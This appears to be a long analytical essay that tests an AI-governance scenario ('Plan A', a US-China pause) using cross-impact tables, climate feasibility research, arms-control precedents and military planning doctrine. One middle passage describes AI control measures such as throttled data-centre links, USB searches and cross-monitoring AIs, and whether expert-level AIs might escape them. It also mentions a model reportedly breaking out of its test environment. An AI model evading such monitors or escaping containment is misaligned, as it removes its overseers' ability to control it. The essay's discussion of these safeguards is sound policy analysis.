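| Combination | Total for "ready" | Total for "deal" | Total for "slow" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ready, deal, slow | +2 | +1 | +3 | Consistent |
| Ready, deal, fast | 0 | +3 | +3 | Rejected: progress should be slow |
| Ready, no deal, slow | 0 | +1 | −2 | Rejected: there should be a deal, and progress should be fast |
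| Ready, no deal, fast | −2 | +3 | −2 | Rejected: verification should not be ready, and there should be a deal |
| Not ready, deal, slow | +2 | −3 | +3 | Rejected: verification should be ready, and there should be no deal |
| Not ready, deal, fast | 0 | −1 | +3 | Rejected: there should be no deal, and progress should be slow |
| Not ready, no deal, slow | 0 | −3 | −2 | Rejected: progress should be fast |
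| Not ready, no deal, fast | −2 | −1 | −2 | Consistent |

Two worlds are internally consistent, one like Plan A and one roughly like the present. Both are stable, so showing that the good world is consistent doesn't show how to get there from the bad one.

Suppose the American government starts a crash programme that adds 3 points to "verification ready". In the bad world, this raises the total for "ready" from −2 to +1, so the technology gets built. The total for a deal is then +3, so the two countries sign, and the deal slows progress. Once progress has slowed, "ready" totals +2 even without the programme, so the government could stop paying for it and the good world would last.

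Now suppose a critic thinks fast progress makes a deal much harder, because the country in the lead expects to win. The critic changes that score from +1 to −3. The crash programme still produces the technology, but the total for a deal is now −1, so nobody signs. The good world is as consistent as before, because progress in it is slow and the changed score doesn't apply, but the crash programme no longer leads to it. The planner and the critic can agree that the good world is consistent and still disagree about whether fast progress makes governments more or less willing to sign.

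Because the method adds scores, several weak influences can outweigh an essential condition. If no government would ever sign a deal it couldn't verify, a score of −2 is misleading, because enough fear could still outweigh it in the total. The quality of the scores also depends on the judgment of the people who choose them. A study with 20 factors of three states each needs 3,420 scores, although a computer can add them.

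### The emissions scenarios

In 2000 the United Nations' Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published 40 scenarios for future greenhouse gas emissions, based on four storylines about how population, economies and technology might develop. The panel assigned the scenarios no probabilities and treated them all as equally sound, and climate researchers relied on them for years.

Vanessa Schweizer and Elmar Kriegler applied cross-impact balances to these scenarios in *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios* (2012) and found that the four storylines varied widely in internal consistency. The method can also search all the combinations that nobody wrote up, and they concluded that the panel had included too few futures in which the world develops by burning a lot of carbon.

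The world had recently been moving in that direction. Raupach and colleagues (2007), in *Global and regional drivers of accelerating CO2 emissions*, found that emissions grew by 1.1% a year in the 1990s but by more than 3% a year from 2000 to 2004, faster than in the panel's most fossil-heavy scenario. This suggests that experts who write storylines by hand can overlook consistent futures as well as include inconsistent ones. It doesn't show that the method can predict anything, and growth slowed again in the 2010s.

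The most important futures for a plan's writer to look for are bad ones that the plan itself might lead to. In the critic's version of the example above, the crash programme ends with working verification technology, no deal and fast progress. A writer who had already decided on a good ending might never consider that outcome.

### The missing verification technology

The AI Futures Project found one inconsistency in its own draft of Plan A, which relied on verification technology that didn't exist. The project had wanted America and China to pause before either had an AI that could outperform the best human programmers. It added a crash programme to develop the technology, named "Operation Warp Speed for Verification" after the American programme that sped up Covid vaccines, and says the discovery also changed its current policy priorities.

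In the draft, the cause was too weak to produce its effect. Governments can sign a treaty they cannot check, but two governments that deeply distrust each other have little reason to keep one. In the three-factor example, this is the world with a deal and slow progress but no verification, where the total for a deal is −3.

Adding the programme repaired the story, but the repair relies on the factual claim that engineers could build the equipment in time. Astral Codex Ten's estimate of one or two years makes the timing tight. If the equipment had to be ready when companies resume training larger models in January 2030, a two-year programme would need to start by January 2028, before the wise president is elected. A one-year programme would need to start as that president took office. The restart date could move, so a delay would probably lengthen the pause without wrecking the plan.

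Engineers have begun some of this work. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the firm's own pilot on a rack of Nvidia chips. The pilot records traffic in and out of the rack and repeats some of the computation to check that the machines did what their owner declared. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment and publishes the results, including the failures. Rodriguez and Cox, in their summary of Kokotajlo's interview with 80,000 Hours, still list building and testing these devices among the jobs that need people. A pilot on one rack is good evidence that the idea is plausible, but much weaker evidence that two rival countries could install such equipment in all their large data centres within two years.

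### Five years at the level of top experts

In the story, AI matches the top human experts from 2035 to about 2040 but does not surpass them. One reader of the launch post found it implausible that people would still be free to decide whether to hand over power after millions of such AIs had worked for years with all the research public. The reader thought the story delayed superintelligence artificially to leave room for more plot.

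A scenario can have millions of expert-level AIs and no superintelligence without contradicting itself. The objection is that the AIs would cause superintelligence, either by building it or by escaping from the people who were supposed to stop them. Whether they would depends on how strong the restraints in Plan A are.

Astral Codex Ten describes these restraints. Connections out of the data centres are so slow that copying an AI's weights over them would take decades. Guards search everyone for USB drives on the way in and out. AIs from other companies and countries watch for suspicious behaviour and report it to people, and human testers keep trying to break the security.

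In its reply, the AI Futures Project divides the objection into two questions. The first is whether such measures, with companies required to make a solid case for safety, can control AIs up to about the level of top experts. If they can't, the group says, the pause should come at a lower level where they can. The second is whether people could then solve alignment within a couple of years. If not, the pause would last longer. The reader answered that control would require going back to AIs that predate reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

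This flexibility makes the plan less likely to contradict itself, but weaker AIs would do less of the alignment research, so the pause would probably have to last longer. Plan A already expresses doubt that the deal would last. If the highest safe level of AI capability were far below that of human experts, the research might take longer than the deal could last, and the plan would be consistent only if the deal were much more durable.

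The AIs' work could also undermine the pause. Alexander imagines people putting tens of billions of researcher-years into alignment. But the group says in the comments that alignment probably can't be solved without also improving AI algorithms. Research meant to end the pause safely would therefore make it easier to build a more capable AI during the pause. The group accepts some of this progress and includes it in its model, but regulators would have to prevent anyone from using the better algorithms to train a stronger AI.

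Readers can't tell from the story whether the guards and monitors would succeed, because that is a question of fact. The OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment in July 2026 is a bad sign, though OpenAI was presumably not using anything like Plan A's precautions. Experiments could reveal more, especially if testers gave AIs a chance to escape and reported how often the AIs succeeded.

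### Public research and slow progress

Plan A asks companies to publish almost all their research, but it also needs AI algorithms to improve slowly. One reader argued that these aims conflict because open publication has driven most progress in AI. The reader's main example was the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which Google published in 2017 and OpenAI and Anthropic later built on. The reader feared that somebody would eventually publish an algorithm so efficient that a modest computer could run a superhuman AI, and that no treaty about giant data centres would help by then.

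The group's main answer is that a company has less reason to pay for research if it has to publish its discoveries, because it can't keep them from competitors. Another reader compared published research to a public good, which people tend to underfund because everyone can use it for free. The group agreed and said this was what it wanted.

A company may still profit from being first. Publishing also helps attract researchers, who like to get credit for their work. Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the plan, found this argument compelling, according to a commenter whose podcast featured him. Dean said that regulators, not transparency alone, would have to do most of the slowing.

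One reader doubted that regulators could act before a new AI technique spread, and wrote a short scenario to explain why. An Indian company publishes a paper on a new training dataset, and academics notice that its model seems subtly smarter. The paper is too vague for them to reproduce the work. The American regulator has only 200 staff, 50 of whom joined because they worry about an ocean data centre harming fish. By the time its talks with the Indian regulator make progress, European and American companies have probably copied the technique.

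The reader concluded that this kind of regulation could slow progress by no more than half. That would not be enough, because Lifland expects the climb to dangerous AI to take about six times as long under Plan A as under Plan D. Limits on compute would have to provide much of the remaining delay. The reader would rather have governments control chips and the factories and machines that make them, because these are physical objects.

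Keeping research secret has problems too. In the launch post's comments, the reader who objected to publication proposed restricting advanced knowledge to vetted researchers, with American and Chinese officials placed in each other's laboratories. Another commenter pointed out that both governments would then learn about any extremely efficient algorithm, and each could run it secretly. *total research transparency would be nice*, an essay by someone who works at METR, argues that anything less than full openness would make it harder to know whether people can trust the AIs. Publication may be worthwhile even if it speeds up research somewhat, because it exposes dangers.

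Some published discoveries would help a cheat more than others. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reports experiments on switching from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer. At one small scale, the switch had the same effect as using about six times as much compute. At a scale a hundred times larger, it was equivalent to about 28 times as much. A secret project with few chips would gain relatively little from published discoveries like this. Companies operating legally would gain more as they built bigger data centres, so regulators would still have to restrain them.

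Public research and slow progress can exist together, so this dispute isn't about a contradiction either. Somebody filling in a cross-impact table might reasonably be unsure whether to write a plus or a minus for publication's overall effect on the speed of research. Epoch AI's *the least understood driver of ai progress* points out that many of the fiercest arguments about AI depend on software progress, which few people understand well. One of Larsen's open questions is how much this progress would slow if governments limited the largest experiments. If it wouldn't slow much, he says, the plan may need to limit total compute instead.

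## How energy researchers judge whether each step is feasible

A plan can be free of contradictions and still be impossible to carry out. Climate researchers faced this problem after governments agreed in Paris in 2015 to try to limit global warming to 1.5°C. To find out how the world could do it, the researchers used integrated assessment models, computer models that link the economy, energy, land use and the climate. The user sets a limit, and the model calculates the cheapest combination of measures that meets it, such as wind farms, new forests and machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air.

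If the model finds no combination, the goal is probably out of reach under those assumptions. If it finds one, governments may still be unable to carry it out. For example, a model closes a coal plant when that is the cheapest option, but in a real country the plant's owners, its workers and the politicians who need their votes may keep it open. In *On the political feasibility of climate change mitigation pathways* (2020), Jewell and Cherp therefore separate pathways that work in a model from pathways that people could follow. In a 2026 interview with Falling Walls, *Breaking the Wall of Apolitical Climate Futures*, Jewell complains that the scenarios behind climate policy still have technologies growing at whatever speed the goal requires.

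The models could also lend false support to the target. Politicians chose a temperature, modellers found pathways to it, and politicians could then cite those pathways as evidence that the target was achievable. Jewell and Cherp (2023) add in *The feasibility of climate action* that modellers who work closely with governments may be reluctant to ask whether those governments can do what a pathway requires.

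In *All options, not silver bullets, needed to limit global warming to 1.5°C*, Warszawski and colleagues (2021) checked 50 pathways from a 2018 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. They used published estimates to classify each pathway's reliance on five kinds of measure by 2050 as reasonable, challenging or speculative. For example, they considered it reasonable to remove up to 3 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and store it underground, challenging to remove up to 7 billion, and speculative to remove more. None of the 50 pathways kept all five measures within the reasonable range, and only 22 kept all five out of the speculative range. The most common excess was in underground storage.

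### Able, as opposed to willing

Jewell and Cherp define feasible as "do-able under realistic assumptions". Their example is a woman who wants to cross a lake. It is plausible that she will cross if she gets a boat and learns to sail. It is feasible if she already has the boat and is taking lessons, and probable only if she also needs something on the other side. This definition suits normative scenarios, whose authors don't claim that anybody will choose to follow them.

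A 2020 paper by energy researchers divides the question of feasibility into three parts: what has to happen, when and where, and who would have to do it. A step is feasible if those people can bear its burdens, including political ones such as lost votes. For example, an alliance of countries, cities and states promised to give up coal power. Its members mostly had plants over 35 years old and got less than a fifth of their electricity from coal. China's plants were 12 years old on average and supplied about 70% of its electricity, so the same promise would have been a far greater burden for China. Germany also faced a heavy burden, but its government could negotiate with everyone involved and afford more than €40 billion for the affected communities.

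Limits such as low capacity make a step less likely to succeed but rarely rule it out, whereas no amount of political skill can overcome a physical limit. Jewell and Cherp therefore think it is more useful to compare the feasibility of two plans than to declare one impossible.

The answer to "who?" also depends on whom the plan advises. A study of carbon taxes written for the American government can reasonably assume that lawmakers are free to set any rate, but not that businesses and consumers will accept it. This is close to the rule that a plan can fairly assume only that the people it advises will take the advice. If Plan A advises an American president, then the consent of Beijing, Congress and the AI companies is a constraint, and Plan A has to show that the president could get it.

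### Mechanisms and precedents

There are two ways to estimate whether a step will work, which Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues called the inside view and the outside view. Taking the inside view means studying the case itself for obstacles and ways around them, while taking the outside view means ignoring most of the details and asking how similar attempts went. A couple who plan to renovate their kitchen in six weeks may have a sensible schedule for the plumber and the tiler, but if their friends' kitchens all took four months, theirs probably will too.

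Jewell and Cherp combine the two views in five steps. They apply the method to an official Australian scenario that replaces coal power with wind and solar by about 2040:

1. Define the step precisely, including its size, place and date. Here it is the fall in coal's share of Australian electricity each decade.
2. Find a reference class, meaning a set of similar past cases. Britain has cut its coal power sharply, and France did the same with oil.
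3. Measure the cases on a common scale, such as the share of the country's electricity, so that large and small countries are comparable.
4. Record what helped or hindered each case, such as whether demand for electricity was growing.
5. Compare the plan with the cases, then adjust for whatever is different this time.

The decline Australia plans for the 2020s resembles Britain's from 1988 to 1998, and the one it plans for the 2030s resembles Britain's from 2007 to 2017 and France's from 1974 to 1984. But Britain had a long pause between its two declines, and its electricity use was falling during the second. France replaced its oil with nuclear power. Australia expects neither falling demand nor nuclear plants, so it would have to match the fastest cases without the conditions that made them possible. This comparison is more useful than a verdict of feasible or infeasible because it shows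 Australian officials which conditions they need substitutes for.

The outside view can mislead because the future may differ from the past. Solar panels, for example, got cheaper much faster than most forecasters expected. Jewell and Cherp reply that falling costs, helpful policies and imported technology sped up past transitions too, while vested interests slowed them down. Anyone who expects a faster transition this time should explain why the balance of these forces will change.

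The choice of cases can also decide the answer. If the analyst insists on close similarity, there may be only two or three cases. If the analyst accepts looser matches, a critic can dismiss most of them as irrelevant. One study of falling fossil fuel use left out declines caused by war or economic collapse because they were too unlike anything in the climate scenarios. That was reasonable, but including them might have changed the conclusion about how fast fossil fuel use can fall.

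### Scores and what they hide

Some researchers prefer to score a whole pathway. One method, which Jewell and Cherp discuss, uses 24 measures with fixed thresholds to rate each decade of a pathway on physical, technological, economic, social and institutional feasibility. If wind's share of electricity rises by more than 10 percentage points in a decade, the feasibility concern is medium, and above 20 points it is high. For nuclear power, which is slower to build, the thresholds are 5 and 10 points. Retiring a fifth of coal power early raises medium concern, and retiring half raises high concern.

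When researchers applied the method to pathways that limit warming to 1.5°C, the greatest concerns were institutional. In many pathways, emissions fell quickly in regions whose governments seemed poorly equipped to cut them. Technology and social change raised fewer concerns, though for social change this was partly because the models produced so little data on it. Waiting ten years before acting reduced concerns about the early years but increased them overall.

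A pathway's overall score can hide the one problem that matters. The method combines the five ratings using a geometric mean, which lets good ratings partly offset bad ones. Suppose low concern counts as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3. A pathway with four low ratings and one high rating scores about 1.25, while a pathway with five medium ratings scores 2. The first looks much better, but it will fail if its one high rating is for something no government can do. The method was designed more to map concerns than to give a final judgement, and that is probably the best way to use it.

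Bertram, Brutschin and colleagues, in *Feasibility of peak temperature targets in light of institutional constraints* (2024), built the institutional limits into eight models. They limited how quickly emissions could fall and how high a carbon price could go, based on a measure of how effective each region's government is and on how fast countries had cut sulphur dioxide pollution. Without these limits, the most ambitious policies had about a 50% chance of keeping peak warming below 1.6°C. With the limits, the chance fell to between 5% and 45%, depending on the model and the assumptions. Limits on technology alone made much less difference.

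This suggests that critics of an AI plan should spend at least as much time on the government departments as on the devices. But a government's overall rating may not be a good guide to how well it would do a particular job. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, the blogger Dave Friedman points out that China is good at building infrastructure and directing companies but badly suited to independent audits and honest disclosure of military work. America has stronger courts and more private expertise, but its government can't reorganise an industry quickly. Friedman thinks Plan A assumes each country has the other's strengths.

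### The dams that kept the lights on

Even experts can struggle to find one unrealistic step in a detailed plan. In 2015 Mark Jacobson, an engineer at Stanford University, and three colleagues published a proposal to use only wind, water and sunlight for all electricity, transport, heating and industry in the mainland United States by the 2050s. In their simulation, supply met demand for six years at low cost, without nuclear power, natural gas or large batteries for the grid.

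Any such system has difficulty meeting demand when there is little wind or sun. In 2017 Christopher Clack and 20 co-authors published a critique in the same journal, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They noticed that one graph showed the country's dams producing nearly 1,300 gigawatts at their peak, although the proposal called for less than 150 gigawatts of hydropower. They concluded that the model contained a major error.

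Jacobson's group replied that it was an assumption. The dams would use about as much water each year as before, but their owners would add enough turbines to release it roughly fifteen times as fast when the country needed power. The group admitted leaving the cost of the turbines out of its total and estimated that including it would add only a few per cent. Clack and his co-authors answered that the original paper had not mentioned this expansion, and they doubted that real dams and rivers could cope with it. Jacobson sued Clack and the journal's publisher for defamation, then dropped the case in 2018.

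A reader who checked the annual figures would have found nothing wrong, because the dams produced a normal amount of energy over the year. The problem appeared only in the hours when the other sources all fell short and the plan relied on the dams. Checking the assumption against a reference class would have helped. Once someone states it openly, the natural question is whether any country has multiplied the power of its existing dams by fifteen, or even by three.

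The proposal's plan for heat storage had a similar weakness. It relied on storing summer heat underground for the winter nationwide, but the leading example was a development of 52 houses in Alberta. That example shows the technique works, but gives little evidence of how fast a country could install it everywhere.

In 2018 Jacobson and colleagues published new simulations in which other kinds of storage kept the grid stable without any extra turbines. If those simulations are correct, the goal did not require the dams that the 2015 version relied on. A critic who finds an impossible step has therefore refuted one route, but still has to check whether another route could reach the same goal.

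### Counting the world's chips in three years

One step in Plan A matters as much as those dams. By the end of 2029, America and China are each confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI compute. In the story, counting the compute takes less than a year. Friedman puts the whole change, from immature prototypes to near-total accounting and worldwide enforcement, at about three years, which seems to include the time needed to develop the equipment.

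The inside view is fairly encouraging. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo argues that about 99% of the relevant compute is in large data centres whose owners could declare it. The first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre. Money is therefore unlikely to be the obstacle, but time may be. Friedman reports that the project's own assessment lists much of the core work, including physical inspection and large-scale monitoring, as not started or not on track.

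For the outside view, the natural reference class is arms-control treaties with inspections.

| Treaty | Talks began | Signed | First inspections | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate-range missiles (INF) | 1981 | 1987 | 1988 | about 7 years |
| Long-range nuclear weapons (START I) | 1982 | 1991 | 1995 | about 13 years |
| Chemical weapons | 1980 | 1993 | 1997 | about 17 years |
| Long-range nuclear weapons (New START) | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | about 2 years |

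Only New START took less than three years, and it replaced START I, under which the two countries had already carried out inspections for well over a decade. A first agreement between America and China would have no such experience to build on. On this evidence, three years would be exceptionally fast.

But negotiations took most of those years. Once the INF treaty took effect, American inspectors visited more than a hundred Soviet sites in about two months. If the United States and China had already agreed, a year might be enough to visit the big data centres, so Plan A's timetable seems harder for diplomats to meet than for inspectors.

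Confirming that a declaration is complete takes longer than checking what it lists. Even after South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons and opened its records, inspectors needed about two years in the early 1990s to satisfy themselves that it had declared all its nuclear material. Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared sites but missed a large secret programme. Plan A needs confidence about the last 1% in two enormous countries, at least one of which has a strong motive to hide something.

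The comparison is imperfect in several ways, some of which help Plan A. Advanced AI chips and data centres are much harder to hide than a missile in a forest, because only a few factories can make the chips, their sales leave commercial records, and a large data centre uses as much electricity as a city.

Other differences make the job harder. An inspector can identify a missile largely by measuring it, but looking at a chip doesn't reveal what it is computing. Private companies own most of the chips, and a thorough inspection could expose their secrets to a foreign competitor. Factories also make more chips every month, whereas the INF treaty abolished a class of missile, so the number only had to go down. Most importantly, the superpowers gave up weapons they could manage without, but Plan A restricts what both governments may consider the world's most valuable technology.

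The table is also too favorable to treaties, because it includes only talks that succeeded. Negotiators worked from 1995 to 2001 on an inspection system for the ban on biological weapons, but the United States rejected the draft, and the ban still has no inspectors. Adding cases like this to the reference class would lower the estimated odds of reaching an agreement and lengthen the estimated time.

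### Would Washington and Beijing want the deal?

Friedman objects that Plan A works out how governments could watch each other's data centres, when the hard part is getting them to accept the arrangement. Inspectors can discover that a country has broken a rule, but they can't give it a reason to keep the rule once its leaders, its technology or its relative power have changed. He also thinks Washington would refuse the terms because they would give China access to algorithms and time for its companies to catch up. But if America kept a decisive lead, Beijing would see the deal as a way to hold China back.

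1a3orn doubts that China would feel it needed a deal. America's AI models were perhaps eight months ahead, but China led in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and much else. It is unclear whether the gap will grow, whether eight months would be enough to dominate a rival and, if so, whether Chinese leaders would notice in time. A rising and confident country that doesn't expect to be defeated might not accept some of the most invasive inspections in history.

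In its reply, the AI Futures Project concedes that its argument would be much weaker if China caught up, or failed to realise that a gap of a few months could be fatal. But it adds that America would then have more reason to want a deal, because the country that is behind usually does.

A deal requires both countries to want it at the same time. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each government values winning the race at 1, losing at 0 and an enforced tie at 0.5, and both get 0 if they lose control of AI. If Washington thinks it has an 80% chance of winning, it will prefer to race unless it puts the chance of losing control above 37.5%, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. Beijing, with a 20% chance of winning, would take the tie even if it saw no risk of losing control.

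If China caught up and both sides knew it, each would have a 50% chance of winning, and even a slight fear of losing control would make both prefer the tie. This supports the group's reply. But if each side thought it had a 70% chance of winning, both would refuse the tie unless they put the chance of losing control above about 29%. The confident China that 1a3orn describes is therefore a serious obstacle mainly if America is confident too, which it may well be.

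A leader who shared the authors' fears would readily accept, because Lifland gives Plan D, the unrestrained race, only a 25% chance of avoiding an AI takeover. Friedman thinks the plan relies on Chinese leaders adopting this view once they understand AI better. He says they might understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to stronger AI under a regime that exposed their research and weakened the Party's control. In the calculation, they would then value the tie at less than 0.5.

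1a3orn adds that mutually assured compute destruction would replace a vague risk with a new danger that leaders could picture clearly. If China came to depend less on AI chips than America did, it might gain from triggering the destruction, even if it lost its own data centres. The sign that AI was getting out of control might also be a disputed judgement by a panel of experts, whereas a nuclear launch can be detected by radar.

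One close historical precedent is discouraging. In 1946 America, then the only country with nuclear weapons, proposed putting atomic energy under an international authority with powers of inspection. By the group's reasoning, the Soviet Union should have been keen because it was behind, but it refused. It wanted America to destroy its bombs before inspections began, rather than afterwards as America proposed. Three years later the Soviets tested their own bomb. They had expected to catch up, and 1a3orn thinks China may expect the same.

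Kokotajlo's interviewer asked him about a later precedent, the nuclear nonproliferation treaty. He sees a similarity, because the leading power restrained itself to get a deal, but also a large difference. In Rodriguez and Cox's account, he notes that nuclear weapons are very unlikely to turn on their owners, and that a president couldn't easily use them to become a dictator at home. America might therefore want to restrain its own AI even if it were sure of beating China. That is a good reason for Americans to want a deal, but it would persuade only leaders who believe in the danger, and a president who hoped to gain power from AI would have the opposite motive.

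Other countries have to agree too. Friedman expects Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, which all matter to the chip supply, to bargain for security guarantees and exemptions. Mowshowitz is less worried about smaller partners, and doesn't think it would be especially hard to persuade Canadians to accept Chinese data centres if the deal made economic sense.

Friedman would start with hotlines, shared tests for a few catastrophic abilities and limited inspections, and treat Plan A as a distant possible endpoint. Kokotajlo has moved partly towards this position, as he now prefers to start with domestic regulation. According to Rodriguez and Cox, he argues that slowing America down first would be less risky than it sounds, because Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress and would slow down too. Friedman and Kokotajlo still disagree about how much time there is. Building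 up an agreement in layers is clearly better if superintelligence is two decades away, but if it is four years away, an approach that took as long as START I would finish far too late.

### Do crises make the impossible possible?

Mowshowitz replies to people who say governments would never do this by arguing that political proposals look hopelessly naive until the reasons for them become compelling and things suddenly change. He adds that the American government's response to Anthropic's Mythos model would also have sounded fantastical if somebody had described it in advance.

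Jewell and Cherp are more sceptical. They accept that extreme motivation can make up for low capacity, but in their experience this is rare. Most countries that introduced nuclear power had stable politics and an economy worth more than $50 billion. Pakistan introduced it with an economy of $13 billion, not long after a violent change of regime, because it was alarmed by India's bomb programme.

The same crisis can prompt a successful response in one country and a failed one in another. After oil prices soared in 1973, France ordered dozens of nuclear reactors, and by 1985 they supplied about two-thirds of its electricity. President Nixon promised that America would no longer need foreign oil by 1980, but that year it imported slightly more than in 1973. France had a state-owned electricity company and an industry that already knew how to build reactors, while Nixon's goal depended on Congress,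 the oil companies and millions of drivers. Similarly, Covid vaccines arrived within a year partly because scientists had already spent decades on the methods behind them.

Crises have also brought enemies together. Kokotajlo cites the Second World War, when American and Soviet officials who distrusted each other were in constant contact about strategy and supplies. He expects Plan A to look more like this than like a treaty that leaders sign before going home. The wartime alliance formed within months of Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941. But America didn't need inspectors to know that the Soviets were fighting Germany, and the cooperation broke down soon after Germany was defeated.

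In August 2013 a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and America threatened air strikes. Syria joined the chemical weapons treaty within weeks, and by the following summer about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals had left the country. This was much faster than anything in the table of treaties. But Syria had not declared everything, and inspectors were still asking about the gaps ten years later. The threat of force produced a quick but dishonest declaration from a weak country, and nobody could threaten America or China in the same way.

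The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is probably the best guide to how governments might respond to a frightening AI accident. Within a year, the United States and the Soviet Union had set up a hotline and banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. Both leaders had said they wanted to ban underground tests too, but instruments couldn't reliably tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so a ban would have needed inspections. Kennedy asked for seven a year and Khrushchev offered three. They left underground tests out of the treaty, and both countries went on testing for nearly three decades. If the equipment for checking data centres is still at the pilot stage when the AI crisis comes, governments may likewise ban only what they can already verify.

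## How military planners test a plan against opponents and failed assumptions

Military planners have to expect an intelligent opponent to study their plan and try to make it fail. Energy planners face lobbying and lawsuits, but few of their problems come from an opponent who gains by deceiving them. Plan A would bind two rival governments, each with a motive to cheat and the power to withdraw, so it also needs to be tested the way military plans are.

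### Five questions about a finished plan

American officers work from a planning manual, *Joint Pub 5-0*, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff revise every few years. The 2020 edition has five criteria for reviewing a finished plan. An older edition had all of them except completeness.

Suppose a general plans to rescue hostages by helicopter. The plan is inadequate if it sends the helicopters to the wrong city, and infeasible if it needs forty helicopters and the army has twenty. It is unacceptable if the raid would probably kill more people than it saves. It is incomplete if nobody has worked out how the rescuers will get home. It breaks with doctrine if the air force and the army use the same code word for different things.

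| Criterion | What reviewers ask | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Would the plan achieve its aim if people carried it out? | Probably, though Lifland gives it only a 72% chance of avoiding an AI takeover |
| Feasibility | Are there enough people, equipment and time? | There is probably enough money, but three years is very short |
| Acceptability | Is the result worth the cost, and would the law and political leaders allow it? | Doubtful in both Washington and Beijing |
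| Completeness | Does the plan cover who does what, when, where and how? | Detailed on inspecting and destroying data centres, thin on settling disputes between governments |
| Compliance with doctrine | Does the plan follow the methods and terms that the forces share? | No doctrine exists for AI treaties, and arms control is the closest model |

These are minimum requirements, so doing well on one doesn't make up for failing another. A rescue plan with no way home is unacceptable even if it has plenty of helicopters. Some energy researchers instead average their ratings, which lets a good rating partly offset a bad one.

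Officers who are still choosing between courses of action also ask whether the options really differ. A staff that wants its favourite chosen can present it alongside near copies and options that would obviously fail. Plans A, B, D and S clearly differ from one another, while C and C+ differ mainly in who does the slowing.

### When a planner may assume something

No staff knows everything it needs to, so the doctrine lets planners make assumptions. An assumption is legitimate if it is logical, realistic and necessary for planning to continue. For example, planners may not know whether a neighbouring country will open its ports. They may assume it will if they have good reason to expect so and can't plan supplies without an answer. They then have to keep trying to find out, and prepare for a refusal. They may never assume away something the enemy can do, or give their own side abilities it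 doesn't have.

Plan A's assumption of a wise American president partly passes this test, because the plan is advice to that president. But a president elected in 2028 has to leave office by January 2037, about three years before the pause at the level of top human experts ends. At least one successor would have to keep the deal, and the president who signed it can't make that decision for them.

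That assumption is hard to call realistic without some argument. America has left several security agreements that earlier presidents made, including the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002, the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018 and the INF treaty in 2019. Under the doctrine, Plan A could still assume that successors will stay in, because there is no plan without that assumption, but it would need to include a second plan for the case where one of them leaves.

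### Action, reaction, counteraction

Before a commander picks a course of action, the staff play through each option in a wargame. Blue is the planners' own side and red is the enemy. For each important event, blue states its action, red its reaction and blue its counteraction, and the staff record the losses, the time taken and the decisions that came up.

Blue might plan to cross a river by the northern bridge. Red blows up the bridge. Blue can bring up a floating one, but the trucks carrying it are twelve hours behind, so the staff move them to the front of the column before anything has gone wrong. They also see that they need a branch, a version of the plan prepared in advance for a particular "what if?", in this case the loss of the bridge. A sequel covers what follows an operation. Blue may chase the enemy if it crosses easily, or have to dig in if it barely gets across.

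The exercise is much more useful when red, the side playing the opponent, tries to win. A planner who plays both sides tends to choose reactions for red that the plan can handle.

Plan A's dispute over continual learning in 2031 is a good test because it already has the form of a wargame. In the story, the two presidents argue by telephone until Xi accepts a ban. Someone playing Xi to win might refuse and say that America only wants to suppress a Chinese lead, and Blue would then need a counteraction.

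### A deal with no way to settle disputes

According to 1a3orn, Plan A offers almost nothing at this point. It has detailed rules for making compute visible and for destroying it, and it describes how regulators inside each country would control companies. But 1a3orn calls the plan half of a deal, and asks whether the idea is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis", because it has no procedure for governments to decide what those regulators should allow.

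Agreements normally leave the parties with less to fight over. Members of the World Trade Organization agreed to take trade disputes to panels so that the outcome would not depend only on which country could hurt the other more. Plan A weights votes by bargaining power, which produces roughly what would happen without an agreement. 1a3orn expects this to deter governments from signing. An official in Beijing reading a treaty that let America cripple much of China's economy would want to know what would happen before America did so.

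1a3orn also doubts that the gap is an oversight. America and China are the only two main parties, and neither would accept a rule that breaks ties in the other's favour. If other countries hold the deciding votes, both may refuse to accept the result.

The AI Futures Project replies that even this loose structure would improve on the status quo. That is a fair answer to someone who prefers no deal, but a weaker answer to the official in Beijing, who has to decide whether to sign this one.

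Judging by arms control, the problem seems serious but not hopeless. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union set up a Standing Consultative Commission, where officials privately raised complaints about their arms treaties. It had no tie-breaking vote, so neither side could be outvoted. It cleared up many misunderstandings, but it couldn't make a government admit a serious violation. The United States complained in 1983 about a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, and the Soviet Union didn't concede until 1989 that the radar broke the treaty. A similar commission under the INF treaty failed to settle a dispute about a Russian missile, and the treaty ended. Even the trade panels are a mixed example, since the United States blocked the appointment of appeal judges, and by December 2019 too few remained to hear cases.

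A commission would at least add a step between the telephone call and the switches. It would also need a default rule for what happens while the two sides disagree. Suppose either country could suspend a new technique for ninety days while scientists from both examined it. If the suspension then lapsed unless both renewed it, the government that wanted to go ahead would usually win, whereas if it continued until both lifted it, the more cautious government would have a veto. America and China might argue hard over this, but only once, and before either knew whose company would make the next discovery. They would then already have a rule when continual learning came up.

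### Looking for the assumptions that hold the plan up

A wargame tests the moves that somebody thinks of playing. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, described a method that starts from what the plan takes for granted. RAND developed it for the American army, whose long-range planners had been extending trends up to thirty years ahead to get a picture of the likely future. That made some sense during the Cold War and much less once it ended. The method is mainly for improving plans that already exist. It has five steps, shown here with an assumption from Plan A:

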